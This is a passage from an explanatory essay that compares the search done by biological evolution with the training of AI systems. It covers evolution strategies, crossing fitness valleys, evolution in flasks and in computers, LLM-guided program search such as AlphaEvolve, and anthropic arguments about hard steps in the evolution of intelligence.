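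A billion copies for each update would be impractical, so the noise formula can't fully explain fine-tuning. But a model that has already learned from text is an easy place to start, because gradient training has built most of its abilities and fine-tuning may need to adjust them in comparatively few directions. Reinforcement learning on language models also often gives only one score for a long answer, so gradient training has the same problem as in a long game of working out which steps deserve credit. Qiu and colleagues found that the penalty is small at the end of training, but this doesn't settle how large it would be from the beginning.

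Training from scratch is a harder test of the method and needs very large populations. This takes a lot of computation if every copy gets its own million random numbers for each table of weights. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) introduces EGGROLL, which builds each random change by multiplying one or a few columns of random numbers by as many rows. For a table of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, a single column and row need only 2,000 random numbers, and the copies can share most of the remaining arithmetic. According to *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, this adds very little noise. For that table, it raises the factor of 1,000,001 by about 4,000, or 0.4%.

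*Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* reports using EGGROLL to stably train a language model from scratch with only whole-number arithmetic, where ordinary gradients are awkward to use. It attributes this to the large populations, so the result fits the noise formula better than the fine-tuning results do. The noise penalty is still present, but using many copies that each take little compute offsets it. The paper also proves that if the random changes shrink fast enough as the network grows, the update converges to the ordinary gradient. An evolution strategy with small changes therefore estimates the same direction as backpropagation, but with more noise.

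### Where the comparison with a gradient breaks down

These experiments hold the network and the score fixed and compare how fast each method improves the weights. Neither was fixed during evolution. Selection acts on any heritable trait that affects reproduction, so it can change how an animal learns, what body it learns with and what it finds rewarding. A gradient step changes the weights of a network whose layout, learning rule and reward people have chosen.

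Those choices can matter as much as the gradient steps. In hide-and-seek, the penalty for standing near the outer wall and the information available to the judging network both affected how fast or how far the agents progressed, and gradient steps could not change either one. Baker and colleagues had to compare whole training runs to test such choices, so each trial was a run rather than a game, and they had very few trials. In Capture the Flag, weaker agents copied stronger ones, so selection made some of these choices.

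Raj (2012), in *Evolution and the structure of learning agents*, argues that only evolutionary search can supply the structure that efficient learning needs. Raj supposes that a learner with human abilities needs 400 million bits of starting structure, that evolution finds them 30 at a time by trying every combination, and that testing each complete learner takes 25 years. On these assumptions, the search takes 1.7 × 10¹⁷ years of learning in total, or 170 million years if a billion learners live at once.

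The estimate depends on an implausible kind of selection. To gain 30 bits in a generation, one learner in a billion has to be the parent of everyone in the next, whereas the simple limit allows one bit when couples have four children. Raj also leaves out sexual reproduction, and hypothesizes that no learning algorithm could find the structure efficiently. Engineers give networks structure without evolving it, though they are themselves products of evolution. The more useful part of the argument is that if what evolves is the ability to learn, testing one candidate takes a lifetime of learning.

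An animal that lives for ten years continually learns from an enormous amount of sensory information, but apart from what it teaches others, almost all of this learning is lost when it dies. The genome gains information only through the number of offspring the animal left, which may amount to a small fraction of a bit, even though the animal's brain may have learned more than a network does in a long training run. Gradient training has a large advantage over genetic inheritance because the network keeps what it has learned and builds on it in the next game.

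### Converting one into the other

Simulation steps under evolution strategies can be converted into steps under policy gradients, because both methods can train the same network on the same score. For the two-legged walker, the network learned as much from one step under TRPO, a policy gradient method, as from about eight under the evolution strategy. For the swimmer, it learned less than a third as much per step under TRPO as under the evolution strategy. The ratio changes with the task, the size of the network and how much the network has already learned, so it would be a mistake to apply the walker's figure to a language model, let alone to an animal.

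Deaths can be converted into bits, given a model of how genes combine and how much of survival is due to merit, but bits of genome can't be converted into gradient steps. Gigaflow's six million weights take up 24 megabytes when stored as 32-bit numbers, but that is only room for information, like the genome's three billion letters, so it can't fairly be compared with the 30 kilobytes or 18 megabytes that selection might have added to the human genome. A fair comparison would need Hledík and colleagues' measure for networks, which is how far training shifts the weights from where random updates would have left them. Even then, a bit that helps to build a brain wouldn't be equivalent to a bit that makes a driver brake earlier.

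The comparison between Gigaflow and the human lineage since the chimpanzee split depends on the unit. Gigaflow's network was updated up to seven million times, as much as 29 times the lineage's 240,000 generations. But selection tested more candidates. If the lineage had 20,000 births in each generation, probably an underestimate, selection tested 4.8 billion individuals, about 700 for every version of the network. The gap in experience is far wider. At an average of ten years each, those individuals lived for 48 billion years, five million times the 9,500 years that Gigaflow's drivers spent on the road. The lineage also started with a primate brain, while Gigaflow's network started with no driving experience.

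## Did evolution succeed because its search was so large?

Life has produced perhaps 10⁴⁰ cells, but the size of this search may not be why evolution succeeded in building brains. To judge whether size mattered, we need to know what a smaller search would have missed. Nobody can rerun the history of life with smaller populations, but biologists can calculate what extra individuals contribute, and they can run evolution in flasks and computers at several population sizes.

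### What a larger population can find

A larger population produces each single mutation sooner, but this helps only until every useful one-letter change appears in each generation. The stronger argument for scale concerns mutations that help only in combination. A cell may gain nothing from a new receptor until it also makes a matching signal, and until then the altered receptor may do its old job worse. Biologists call this a valley in the fitness landscape, where each single mutation lowers fitness and an improvement requires two or more. If the intermediate mutations are neutral, they call it a plateau.

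Weissman, Desai and colleagues (2009), in *The rate at which asexual populations cross fitness valleys*, worked out how long the crossing takes. In a small population, the first mutation can drift until everyone carries it, and the population then waits for the second. When a large population crosses, the second mutation almost always arises in one of a small minority that temporarily carries the first. Population geneticists call this stochastic tunnelling.

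Most lineages that begin with one neutral mutant die out within a few generations. About one in T lasts for T generations, and by then it has roughly T members and has had about T² births, each of which could produce the second mutation. Let μ be the chance of that mutation per birth and s the advantage of having both mutations, which is also roughly the chance that a double mutant spreads. The lineage will probably succeed once T² × μ × s reaches 1, so it has to last about 1/√(μs) generations. A single mutant's chance of founding such a lineage is therefore about √(μs). With a bacterial mutation rate of 1 in 10¹⁰ for a specified DNA letter and an advantage of 1%, that chance is one in a million. Waiting for both mutations in the same division would take about a million times longer than tunnelling, in which the second mutation arises in a lineage that already has the first.

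At those rates, the formulas of Weissman and colleagues give these waiting times for one particular pair of mutations:

| Population | Generations if the first mutation is neutral | Generations if the first mutation costs 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁶ |
| 10⁸ | 10⁸ | 10¹² |
| 10¹² | about 130,000 | 10⁸ |

At one division a day, 10⁸ generations take about 270,000 years and 10¹² take nearly three billion. Population size matters most when the first step is harmful. If that step lowers fitness by 1%, a population with ten thousand times as many cells crosses the fitness valley ten thousand times sooner. The model assumes that census and effective population sizes are equal, so a real species falls somewhere between two rows of the table.

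Large populations cross wide fitness plateaus surprisingly easily. If three mutations are needed together and the intermediates are neutral, success is only about a hundred times less likely than with two, provided the population is well above 10⁸. Wide valleys are much harder to cross, because when each intermediate reduces fitness by 1%, each extra mutation required makes success about 100 million times less likely. A fitness loss of more than a few parts in a million is enough to slow the crossing, so an intermediate must be very close to neutral to count as neutral.

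Under the same model, a mammal population with an effective size of 10,000 and the human mutation rate would take more than 200 million generations, or over five billion years, to acquire a specified pair of mutations, the first of which is neutral. Waiting for particular pairs is therefore even less plausible for mammals than waiting for particular single mutations.

A population that could cross a fitness valley may take an easier route instead. Ochs and Desai (2015), in *The competition between simple and complex evolutionary trajectories in asexual populations*, simulated populations that could gain either a single mutation that helps at once but leads to a dead end, or a pair of mutations that leads to a higher peak. Small populations sometimes reached the higher peak by drift, and very large ones reached it by tunnelling, but populations of intermediate size mostly took the dead end.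 If the single mutation raises fitness by 1%, the pair raises it by 5%, and the first mutation of the pair is neutral, their formula implies that a bacterial population would need about 4 × 10¹⁴ cells to take the pair half the time. Some ocean microbes may have that many cells, but no animal with a brain has ever had a population close to that size.

In sexual species, a larger population can even take longer to cross a fitness valley. Weissman, Feldman and Fisher (2010), in *The Rate of Fitness-Valley Crossing in Sexual Populations*, added recombination to the model. A little recombination can shorten the crossing by several orders of magnitude because it joins mutations that arose in different individuals, but frequent recombination separates them again. They found that if recombination is frequent and the single mutants are substantially less fit, the crossing time grows exponentially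 with population size, so a large population in effect never crosses.

How a population is divided also matters. Bitbol and Schwab (2014), in *Quantifying the Role of Population Subdivision in Evolution on Rugged Fitness Landscapes*, showed that an asexual population divided into small groups with some migration can cross a fitness valley as fast as its fastest group would alone. Division speeds up crossing significantly only if the groups are small enough for genetic drift to spread the first mutation to every member of a group.

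### Baum's case against brute force

Eric Baum argued in *What Is Thought?* (2004) that evolution can't have worked by brute force, even with his estimate of 10³⁰ to 10⁴⁰ creatures. The average prokaryotic genome has 3.2 million letters, which allows about 10^1,900,000 different sequences. Even 10⁴⁰ creatures could try only a negligible fraction of these, and so could the creatures of a trillion Earths. Since evolution still found working eyes and brains, Baum reasoned, it must have exploited structure in the problem. Good designs must lie near other good designs, and parts that solve one problem must help to solve others.

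This argument counts against the idea that evolution's search learned nothing from earlier trials, which hardly anyone believes. It doesn't count against the view that evolution improved organisms step by step and needed enormous numbers of trials only where no small step was an improvement. As with proteins, the fraction of possible sequences tried matters less than how many good ones a lineage can reach.

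The disagreement is about how often evolution met valleys that only a huge population could cross. *Evolutionary Accessibility of Mutational Pathways* (Franke, Klözer and colleagues, 2011) examines a wide variety of model landscapes and finds a substantial probability that at least one route to the best genotype goes uphill all the way. This is encouraging for Baum, but such a route can be hard to find among all the others, and model landscapes may not resemble real ones. Weissman and colleagues say that very little is known about which landscapes are typical in nature.

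### Evolution in flasks

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from a single ancestor, and researchers have moved a sample of each to fresh medium every day since. The medium contains a little glucose and a lot of citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't take in when oxygen is present. After 15 years, cells that could feed on the citrate appeared in one population and soon dominated it. After 30 years, none of the other eleven populations had evolved this ability, as Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018) note in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*.

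A shortage of individual mutations doesn't seem to explain why citrate use took so long to evolve. Each flask produces roughly 5 × 10⁸ new cells a day, so in 15 years each population had about 2.7 × 10¹² births. At the bacterial mutation rate, any specified one-letter change would have arisen about 270 times in each population. The decisive change was a duplication that put an existing citrate-transport gene next to a switch that turns on when oxygen is present, and it may well have been rarer. But when Lenski's group restarted the successful population from frozen samples, citrate use evolved again only from samples taken after about 20,000 generations, so earlier mutations had apparently made it more likely.

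Microbiologists Scott Minnich and Carolyn Hovde doubt the route is as long as this suggests. In 2016 their group reported citrate-using *E. coli* after as few as 12 generations, in cultures that strongly favoured any cell able to use citrate. Minnich and Hovde agree in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* (2025) that Lenski's flasks have produced no further citrate users in another 20 years. If they are right about the cause, changing the selection pressure did far more than thousands of extra generations. The two accounts are partly compatible, since stronger selection could also preserve an early, weak version of the trait that would otherwise disappear.

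Populations of the same size can also reach different levels of fitness. *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories* reports that by 40,000 to 60,000 generations, fitness differed between Lenski's populations by about 5%, or 3% excluding those that had developed unusually high mutation rates. One population had the lowest fitness at every time tested and also improved least, as if it had got stuck.

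Rozen, Habets and colleagues (2008) varied population size, which Lenski's experiment doesn't do. In *Heterogeneous Adaptive Trajectories of Small Populations on Complex Fitness Landscapes*, they grew *E. coli* for 500 generations at effective sizes of 500,000 and 25 million, some in a simple medium whose only sugar was glucose and some in a broth with many nutrients. The large populations adapted faster in the simple medium, as the standard theory predicts, but the small ones did better on average in the broth. Of the 12 small populations in the broth that they followed more closely, three finished with higher fitness than the best large population, though those three had been behind the other nine at generation 100.

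The likely reason is that in a large population the mutation with the biggest immediate benefit almost always arises and spreads, so large populations all take the steepest path up the fitness landscape. In a small population that mutation may not arise in time, and a less beneficial one can lead to a higher peak. In simulations, some small populations also overtook every large one, but only on a rugged landscape, not a smooth one. The result is striking, but it rests on three populations out of 12 over a short period, and the "small" populations were still larger than the effective population size of almost any mammal.

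In other studies, larger populations mostly did better, though not by much. In *The Properties of Adaptive Walks in Evolving Populations of Fungus*, an experiment with 118 lineages, those with large bottlenecks at each transfer reached an average fitness of 1.48 times their ancestor's, compared with 1.38 for those with small bottlenecks. *Impact of population size on early adaptation in rugged fitness landscapes* reports calculations on eight landscapes measured in the laboratory. The fitness reached early in adaptation generally rose with population size, but on two of the eight it was highest at an intermediate size.

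### Evolution in computers

Flask experiments are too slow for studying how complicated new traits arise. In *Different Evolutionary Paths to Complexity for Small and Large Populations*, LaBar and Adami (2016) used Avida, a system in which short computer programs copy themselves, mutate and compete. A program reproduces faster if it can perform certain logical operations, and each of these abilities counts as a trait. They started every population from a 15-instruction program and ran 100 populations of each size for 250,000 generations.

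The smallest and largest populations evolved the longest genomes, with a median of 35 instructions for populations of 10 and 36 for populations of 10,000. Populations of 10 also had the most traits, with a median of four, compared with one for populations of 1,000 and 10,000 and none for the other sizes. Populations of 10,000 typically ended with fewer traits than populations of 10 despite having a thousand times as many births.

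Small and large populations evolved longer genomes and new traits in different ways. In small populations, drift let slightly harmful insertions spread, and later mutations could then change the extra instructions. Large populations kept only the rare insertions that helped at once, which they found because they tried so many. Longer genomes also raised the number of mutations per copy. When LaBar and Adami held the number of mutations per copy fixed, populations of 10 evolved two traits instead of four.

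Of the 100 populations of 10, 47 died out after accumulating harmful mutations, and the averages exclude them. The small populations' advantage also depended on insertions being as common as deletions. When LaBar and Adami made deletions nine times as common as insertions, that advantage disappeared and only the largest populations had a median above zero. Real organisms, especially bacteria, also tend to have more deletions than insertions. So the experiment shows that scale isn't necessary for complexity in principle, under conditions that may be rare in nature.

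*A system for studying evolution of life-like virtual organisms* describes a simpler simulation in which larger populations improved faster and reached a higher plateau, up to about 1,000 organisms. Beyond that, adding more made almost no difference. The threshold would presumably be higher in a world with more to discover.

### Making random changes useful

If the number of organisms explains only part of evolution's success, the rest has to come from how likely each trial is to be useful. Mutations are random, but they can have coordinated effects. A mutation in a gene that controls growth in all four legs can lengthen all four together, which is much more likely to be useful than lengthening one.

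The computer scientist Leslie Valiant asked what such a process could achieve with a realistic number of trials. In his theory of evolvability (2009), an organism is a rule that maps conditions to actions, such as "flower if it is warm and light". An ideal rule gives the best action in every case, and fitness is how often the organism's rule agrees with the ideal in the conditions it meets. In each generation the organism produces a limited number of mutants, and selection picks among those that do measurably better or, if there are none, among those that do no worse. A class of ideal rules is evolvable if the process can get close to any rule in the class with a population and a number of generations that grow as a fixed power of the number of conditions, rather than exponentially.

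Valiant proved that rules like the flowering one, which require several conditions to hold together, are evolvable if every combination of conditions is equally common, but parity rules are not. A parity rule depends on whether an odd number of certain conditions hold. Any two different parity rules agree exactly half the time, so every wrong rule scores the same and the scores can't guide the search toward the right one. With 100 conditions there are about 10³⁰ parity rules. If every cell in life's history had tried a different one, evolution could have covered all the rules for about 133 conditions, and each further condition would double the number of trials needed.

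This makes Baum's point more precise. Scale can't make a search succeed if the problem has no slope to follow, and a moderate population may be enough if it has one. Valiant's model doesn't show which kind of problem intelligence is. It also fixes the ideal rule in advance, which natural selection doesn't do.

Richard Watson and Eörs Szathmáry argue in *How Can Evolution Learn?* (2016) that evolution improves the variants it tries. Genes that regulate other genes determine which traits vary together. When selection repeatedly favours two traits together, it tends to strengthen the regulatory links between them, much as connections strengthen between brain cells that are active together. Later mutations then tend to change both traits at once. They point out that the mathematics is the same as in some simple learning models. Such models can do well on cases they have never seen if those cases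 resemble their training, and a lineage could likewise produce useful variation in a new environment that shares some structure with the old ones.

This doesn't require foresight, because useful future variation would be a by-product of past selection. But most of the support comes from models, and it is hard to tell how much of the useful variation in real organisms arose this way.

Hannun gives similar weight to how a genome produces a body. He cites work on evolving modular neural networks in which an indirect encoding, where the genome specifies how to build the network instead of listing every weight, solved harder problems much faster than a direct one. Hannun also sketched how the complexity of the most advanced organisms rose over time. The curve stays low for about 3.5 billion years after the Earth formed, then rises sharply with large multicellular organisms. These had far smaller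 populations than the microbes before them, so the steepest gains in complexity came when evolution was testing fewer candidates.

Hannun admits that the curve is based on his own judgement, and it can support the opposite view. Multicellular organisms inherited their gene regulation from microbes, which had evolved it over billions of years and nearly all of those 10⁴⁰ cells. The large microbial search may have produced the structure that later made a large search less necessary.

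Fitness valleys may also be easier to cross than the standard model implies. *Phenotypic Switching Can Speed up Microbial Evolution* simulates cells that can switch, without changing their DNA, to a form in which the normally harmful first mutation is harmless. At some switching rates, this shortens the time to reach the best genotype by many orders of magnitude.

### Artificial evolution as a test

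If scale were the main reason for evolution's success, evolutionary programs should improve steadily as they get more computation. Yampolskiy reviewed such programs and concluded that nobody has evolved non-trivial software from scratch without human help. He counts software as non-trivial if an experienced programmer would need at least an hour to write it. One system, said to write programs autonomously, took 5,700 generations to evolve a program that printed "hi" followed by some stray characters, and 6,057,200 generations to evolve one that printed "I love all humans". That phrase has 17 characters, and Arthur's sticking wheels would find it in under 500 tries.

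Yampolskiy considers several explanations, including incompetent programmers, overly simple environments and a flaw in Darwin's theory, and settles on a lack of computation. In his conclusion, he instead says that the space of working programs is very large and discrete, so small changes rarely lead smoothly from a bad program to a good one. More computation will help if the problem is a shortage of it, but if a typical change breaks a program, more computation mostly produces more broken programs. Yampolskiy also says that longer runs bring steadily diminishing returns, which fits the second reason better.

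*JaxLife* (Lu, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) is a more recent attempt to see what more computation brings. It simulates a world in which agents eat, move, send messages, reshape the terrain and program robots that could in principle carry out any computation. A neural network controls each agent, and an agent with enough energy can copy itself with small random changes to the network's weights. Agents that eat and reproduce more become more common, without any score to maximise.

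Lu and colleagues ran the world for 65,536 steps on one graphics chip, with between 32 and 256 agents. The smallest population produced no meaningful patterns, while larger ones produced large-scale structures. With 128 agents, simple farming appeared, in which agents and robots made striped areas of land more fertile. But other measures didn't rise steadily with population size. Energy use was about the same in the smaller populations, but with 256 agents it boomed and crashed as they exhausted their main food source. Messages between those 256 agents had almost no effect on behaviour. Results also varied greatly with the starting conditions, and an eightfold range of population sizes is too narrow to show a trend.

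Hardware allows much larger populations than this. In 2024 Matthew Moreno, Emily Dolson and colleagues evolved agents on the Cerebras Wafer Scale Engine, a single chip the size of a dinner plate with 850,000 processors. They reported more than a million generations a minute, with populations of up to 16 million. At that speed, the human lineage's 240,000 generations since the split from chimpanzees would take about 15 seconds. But even with 16 million births per generation, matching 10³² animals at that speed would take about 10¹³ years. The purpose was to test the speed and check that researchers could reconstruct the family tree, so the agents were extremely simple, and the experiment doesn't show whether anything complicated would evolve.

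### Letting a language model propose the changes

The largest recent gains in evolutionary search came from proposing better candidates rather than more of them. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, keeps a collection of programs with their scores. It shows some of them to a language model and asks for an improved version, then runs and scores the result automatically. Good programs stay in the collection and become the parents of later ones. The process still relies on variation, inheritance and selection, but a model trained on a vast amount of text and code has replaced random mutation.

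AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 complex matrices in 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 algorithm needs. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, it matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. According to DeepMind, AlphaEvolve needs thousands of samples from its language model, whereas its predecessor FunSearch needed millions. ShinkaEvolve, which Sakana AI released later in 2025, used only about 150 samples to improve on the best known packing of 26 circles in a square. Taking six million generations to print one sentence looks very wasteful beside this, although the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison.

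The language model does for programs roughly what Watson and Szathmáry think development does for bodies. Its changes usually keep the program working and often combine ideas that have succeeded elsewhere, so it wastes far fewer trials. If evolving software is hard mainly because the mutations are poor, the shortage of computation that Yampolskiy described was only part of the problem.

But the language model's proposals are good because it learned from what people have written, including mathematics and code that took them centuries to develop. People also choose the problem, write the program that scores the answers, and usually supply a first solution. We therefore can't infer much from a few thousand trials about how many evolution would need to find the same things without that help. The count also leaves out the computation used to train the model, which for GPT-4 was far more than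 AlphaStar's league used.

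## Could luck hide how much search intelligence needed?

Every estimate of evolution's search so far describes a planet where the search succeeded. If Earth was lucky, an engineer who repeated the process should expect to need more search than Earth did. Shulman and Bostrom compare two scenarios. In Non-hard Intelligence, small improvements lead smoothly from simple nervous systems to brains like ours, and most planets with life evolve such brains. In Hard Intelligence, there is no smooth path, and only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life evolves them, by extraordinary luck. In both scenarios, every civilisation will find that evolution produced its ancestors. Shulman and Bostrom call this an observation selection effect.

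Most traits don't raise this problem. In *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman uses the example of sonar. Humans could have evolved on a planet without bats or dolphins, so if sonar were very hard to evolve, we would probably live on a planet without it. Its presence here is therefore evidence that it isn't very hard to evolve. We can't conclude the same about intelligence, because we would find it on our planet however hard it was to evolve.

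The physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that our existence is no evidence about how easily life starts, and *The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025) puts his argument in terms of Bayes's rule. On this argument, the probability that we find life on Earth is 1 whether life starts easily or hardly ever, so finding it can't favour either view. One objection is that anything we already know would then have a probability of 1 under every theory, so no known fact could ever support a theory.

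The philosopher John Leslie imagines a prisoner who survives a firing squad because all fifty marksmen miss. The prisoner could not have observed any other outcome, but still has good reason to suspect that the marksmen meant to miss. If there had been 10¹⁰⁰ such executions, however, a few prisoners might well have survived by luck. So a survivor's conclusion should depend on the number of executions.

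*On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (Brewer, Lewis and Goodman, 2026) reaches a similar result for planets. If the universe has N suitable planets, each with a probability p of producing observers, our existence supports values of p in proportion to 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, the probability that at least one planet succeeds. This is close to 1 whenever p is well above 1/N, so our existence counts only against values much lower than that. The part of the universe we can see has perhaps 10²⁴ stars, so if p were 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, the whole universe would have to be vastly larger for observers to be likely. Some cosmologists take seriously the possibility that the universe is infinite, in which case our existence would not count against any value of p above zero.

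### Two ways to reason from your own existence

Philosophers disagree about how observers should treat their own existence as evidence. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, observers should reason as if they were randomly sampled from their reference class, the set of observers they count themselves among. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, observers should also, other things equal, treat their own existence as evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist.

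Shulman and Bostrom compare the two with a thought experiment called God's Coin Toss. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a separate numbered room. You know this, and you find that you are in one of the first ten rooms. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

With self-sampling alone, heads and tails are equally likely until you see your room number. If the coin landed heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms, but if it landed tails, only 1% of people are. Seeing a number from one to ten is therefore 100 times as probable under heads, and the probability of heads rises to 100/101, or about 99%.

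With self-indication added, you start out considering tails 100 times as likely as heads, because tails creates 100 times as many people you could be. Learning your room number then shifts the odds 100 to 1 towards heads. The two factors cancel, so heads and tails are equally likely.

The same difference appears in estimating how hard it is for intelligence to evolve. If the reference class is all evolved intelligent beings, every one of them lives where evolution succeeded, whether intelligence is hard to evolve or not. Self-sampling therefore doesn't change the odds between Hard and Non-hard Intelligence, which depend on other evidence. Self-indication multiplies the odds in favour of Non-hard Intelligence by 10¹⁰⁰⁰, because that many times as many planets would have beings like us. Shulman and Bostrom note that even if all the other evidence made Hard Intelligence a trillion trillion times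 as probable as Non-hard Intelligence, a believer in self-indication should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that Hard Intelligence is false.

Even under self-indication, some observations count against evolution being as easy as possible. If intelligence usually arose quickly, few civilisations would find, as we do, that it took more than four billion years. Other civilisations might also have spread through the galaxy before we evolved, and we see no sign of any. Shulman and Bostrom think these observations leave room for intelligence to be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system, but not for anything like Hard Intelligence.

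Many people find it suspicious that such a strong conclusion needs so little evidence. Brewer and colleagues illustrate the problem with a related rule that the statistician Radford Neal proposed in 2006. Under this rule, the evidence is that someone with exactly your memories exists. They imagine Alice, who has spent her whole life in a cell and starts with no idea, to within many orders of magnitude, how often life arises. From her existence alone, she becomes 99.9% sure that life arises on more than one in a thousand suitable planets. Stranger still, under self-indication, anyone who gives even a tiny probability to our universe having infinitely many observers like us must become certain that it does.

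Self-sampling avoids these results, but its answers can depend on the choice of reference class, and no principle settles that choice. Shulman uses planets with civilisations as the reference class. Brewer and colleagues argue that the choice doesn't affect the conclusions as long as the class is large enough for the question, though their arguments are informal and they leave a full theory for later. If they are right, this objection to self-sampling is weaker than critics have claimed, and the evidence from Earth's history becomes worth examining.

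### Octopuses, crows and elephants

The selection effect guarantees that intelligence evolved in our own ancestors, but not that anything similar evolved in other lineages. The last common ancestor of octopuses and humans, which lived at least 560 million years ago, was a tiny wormlike animal with a very simple nervous system. Yet octopuses have more nervous tissue for their size than fish or reptiles, and they use tools and remember what they learn. Crows and ravens separated from our lineage about 300 million years ago. A crow called Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, which separated about 100 million years ago, also use tools.

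If reaching this level from a wormlike ancestor took extraordinary luck, it would probably not have happened several times on one planet. The repeats are therefore strong evidence that the steps from the first nervous systems to animals like crows were not very difficult. They are much weaker evidence about two other stages of evolution.

Animals such as crows, elephants, primates and octopuses may owe some of their intelligence to luck they inherited from a common ancestor. According to Shulman and Bostrom, nervous systems evolved only once, so they could have been arbitrarily hard to evolve. The wormlike ancestor may also have had some inconspicuous feature that made its nervous system easy to build on. Something similar happened with eyes, which evolved many times in very different forms but always used light-sensitive proteins called opsins that the animals' common ancestor already had.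 A lucky event could also have helped several lineages at once. If the asteroid impact that killed off most dinosaurs made room for bigger brains, it did so for crows and elephants as well as primates, though probably less for octopuses.

Luck could also hide in the stretch between crows and humans, since no other living species has reached our level. Octopus or crow intelligence might also be a dead end, like chess programs, which beat everyone at chess but used methods that engineers couldn't turn into general intelligence. Shulman is left with three possibilities: human-level intelligence evolves fairly easily from a wormlike ancestor, there is a very hard step between animals like crows and humans, or the ancestor's brain design was lucky.

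The absence of a second human-level species is weaker evidence for a hard step than it looks. The first species to reach that level may take over the niche and drive its rivals to extinction, as humans may have done to the Neanderthals. If this is typical, most civilisations will find no other species as intelligent as themselves on their planet, however easily intelligence evolves.

### Carter's hard steps

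Carter also drew a pessimistic conclusion from timing. Humans appeared about 4.5 billion years after the Earth formed, and he expected the Sun to keep the planet habitable for about 10 billion years. The two times differ by a factor of only about two, although one depends on biology and the other on the physics of stars.

Carter argued that if intelligence typically took far less than 10 billion years to evolve, we should find ourselves on a much younger Earth. If it typically took about as long as a star lasts, that would be a coincidence. If it typically takes far longer, observers exist only on planets where it evolved unusually fast, and even there it would usually evolve late. He therefore thought the third possibility was the most likely, which would make intelligent life very rare.

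Carter supposed that evolution had to pass through a few "hard steps", which *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (Carter 2007) defines as steps that are unlikely to happen in the time available. On most planets not even the first would happen, but on a few lucky ones they all would.

On those lucky planets, all the hard steps take about the same time, however much they differ in difficulty. The economist Robin Hanson explains this with locks. Someone has an hour to open five locks in a row by trial and error, and the locks would take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. Most attempts fail, and we hear only about the successes. In those, the two easy locks still open fastest, but the other three take about 15 to 20 minutes each, so nobody could tell from the times which was hardest. This is because a lock that takes 100 hours on average is almost equally likely to open in any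 minute of the hour, and so is one that takes a million years.

Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, gives the expected time of the mth of n hard steps on a lucky planet that stays habitable for a time T:

expected time = m × T/(n + 1)

The steps are therefore evenly spaced on average, and the time left after the last one is about as long as the gaps before it. With Carter's 10 billion years, humans came roughly halfway through, which fits a single hard step. In more recent climate models, the Earth is habitable for only 5 or 6 billion years in total. Humans then came about four fifths of the way through, and the formula gives four steps.

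The same model shows why the number of hard steps can't be large. If all n steps happen in time, the chance that they finish within the first four fifths of the available time is 0.8ⁿ. This is 21% for seven steps, which matches Hanson's result, but about 1% for 20 steps and 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ for 100. Luck therefore can't have sped up evolution through hundreds of separate hard steps. If there were only a few, though, we can't use the model to infer how hard they were, because their timing would look the same however hard they were.

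Suppose the last step to human intelligence was hard and became possible only with the ancestor we share with chimpanzees, about six million years ago. On a planet lucky enough for the step to happen, it would be about equally likely to happen at any time in the billion years or so that remained, so the chance of it happening within the first six million is about 1 in 200. A hard last step is therefore plausible only if other animals could have taken it long before. Watson thinks they could, as he sees no fundamental reason why a species with technology couldn't have arisen at any time in the last 500 million years.

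The early origin of life on Earth is weaker evidence that life starts easily than it seems. Life appeared within about 0.5 billion years of the Earth's formation, but observers must find that life began before they did. By a formula Brewer and colleagues quote, which allows for this, an origin at 0.5 billion years is only about three times as probable if life typically starts that fast as if it typically takes trillions of years.

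### Did the Earth set the pace?

In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024, final version 2025), Mills, Macalady and colleagues question whether Earth's history contains any hard steps. They consider the five most popular candidates: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, cells with a nucleus, multicellular animals, and humans. Each seems to have happened only once, which biologists usually take as a sign that it was improbable.

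Mills and colleagues offer two other explanations. A step may have happened several times, with all but one of the resulting lineages dying out. Plants and algae acquired photosynthesis when an ancestral cell took in a bacterium more than a billion years ago, and biologists long considered this a unique event, until they found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done much the same thing about 100 million years ago. It has only three known photosynthetic species, and if they had died out early, nobody would know about the second origin. Or the first lineage to take a step may prevent others from following. For instance, the oxygen that photosynthesis added to the air destroyed the chemical conditions in which life began.

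Mills and colleagues propose that humans arrived late because the Earth wasn't ready for them earlier. They estimate that people need at least 53% of today's oxygen level to live somewhere permanently, and the atmosphere reached that level reliably only about 400 million years ago, when 91% of the Earth's history so far had passed. Carter had said that it was hard to think of a reason for a long delay, and oxygen is a good one. Oxygen explains the earlier steps less well. The amount that multicellular animals need is uncertain by a factor of ten or more, so nobody knows whether they appeared soon after there was enough. Mills and colleagues present their explanation as a testable alternative to the hard-steps model, not a disproof of it.

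In *Life Without Hard Steps?*, Hanson grants that any one step could have waited for the right conditions. His main objection is that the gaps between the candidate steps are similar to one another and to the time the Earth has left, about a billion years, which he thinks would be a remarkable coincidence if there were no hard steps. He adds that if nothing in our past was improbable, there must be an enormous barrier still ahead of us to explain why we see no civilisations spreading through space. Mills and colleagues don't discuss such a barrier.

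Hanson is right that Carter's model predicts the length of time remaining, but the even spacing is weaker support than he suggests. The candidates are 0.84 billion years apart on average, and the longest gap is only two to three times the shortest. The model predicts even spacing only on average, and the gaps in any one history should vary a lot. Under the model, the four gaps between five hard steps would be this even only about 3% to 10% of the time. Researchers have also used even spacing as a test for choosing candidates, so some of the match comes from how they chose them.

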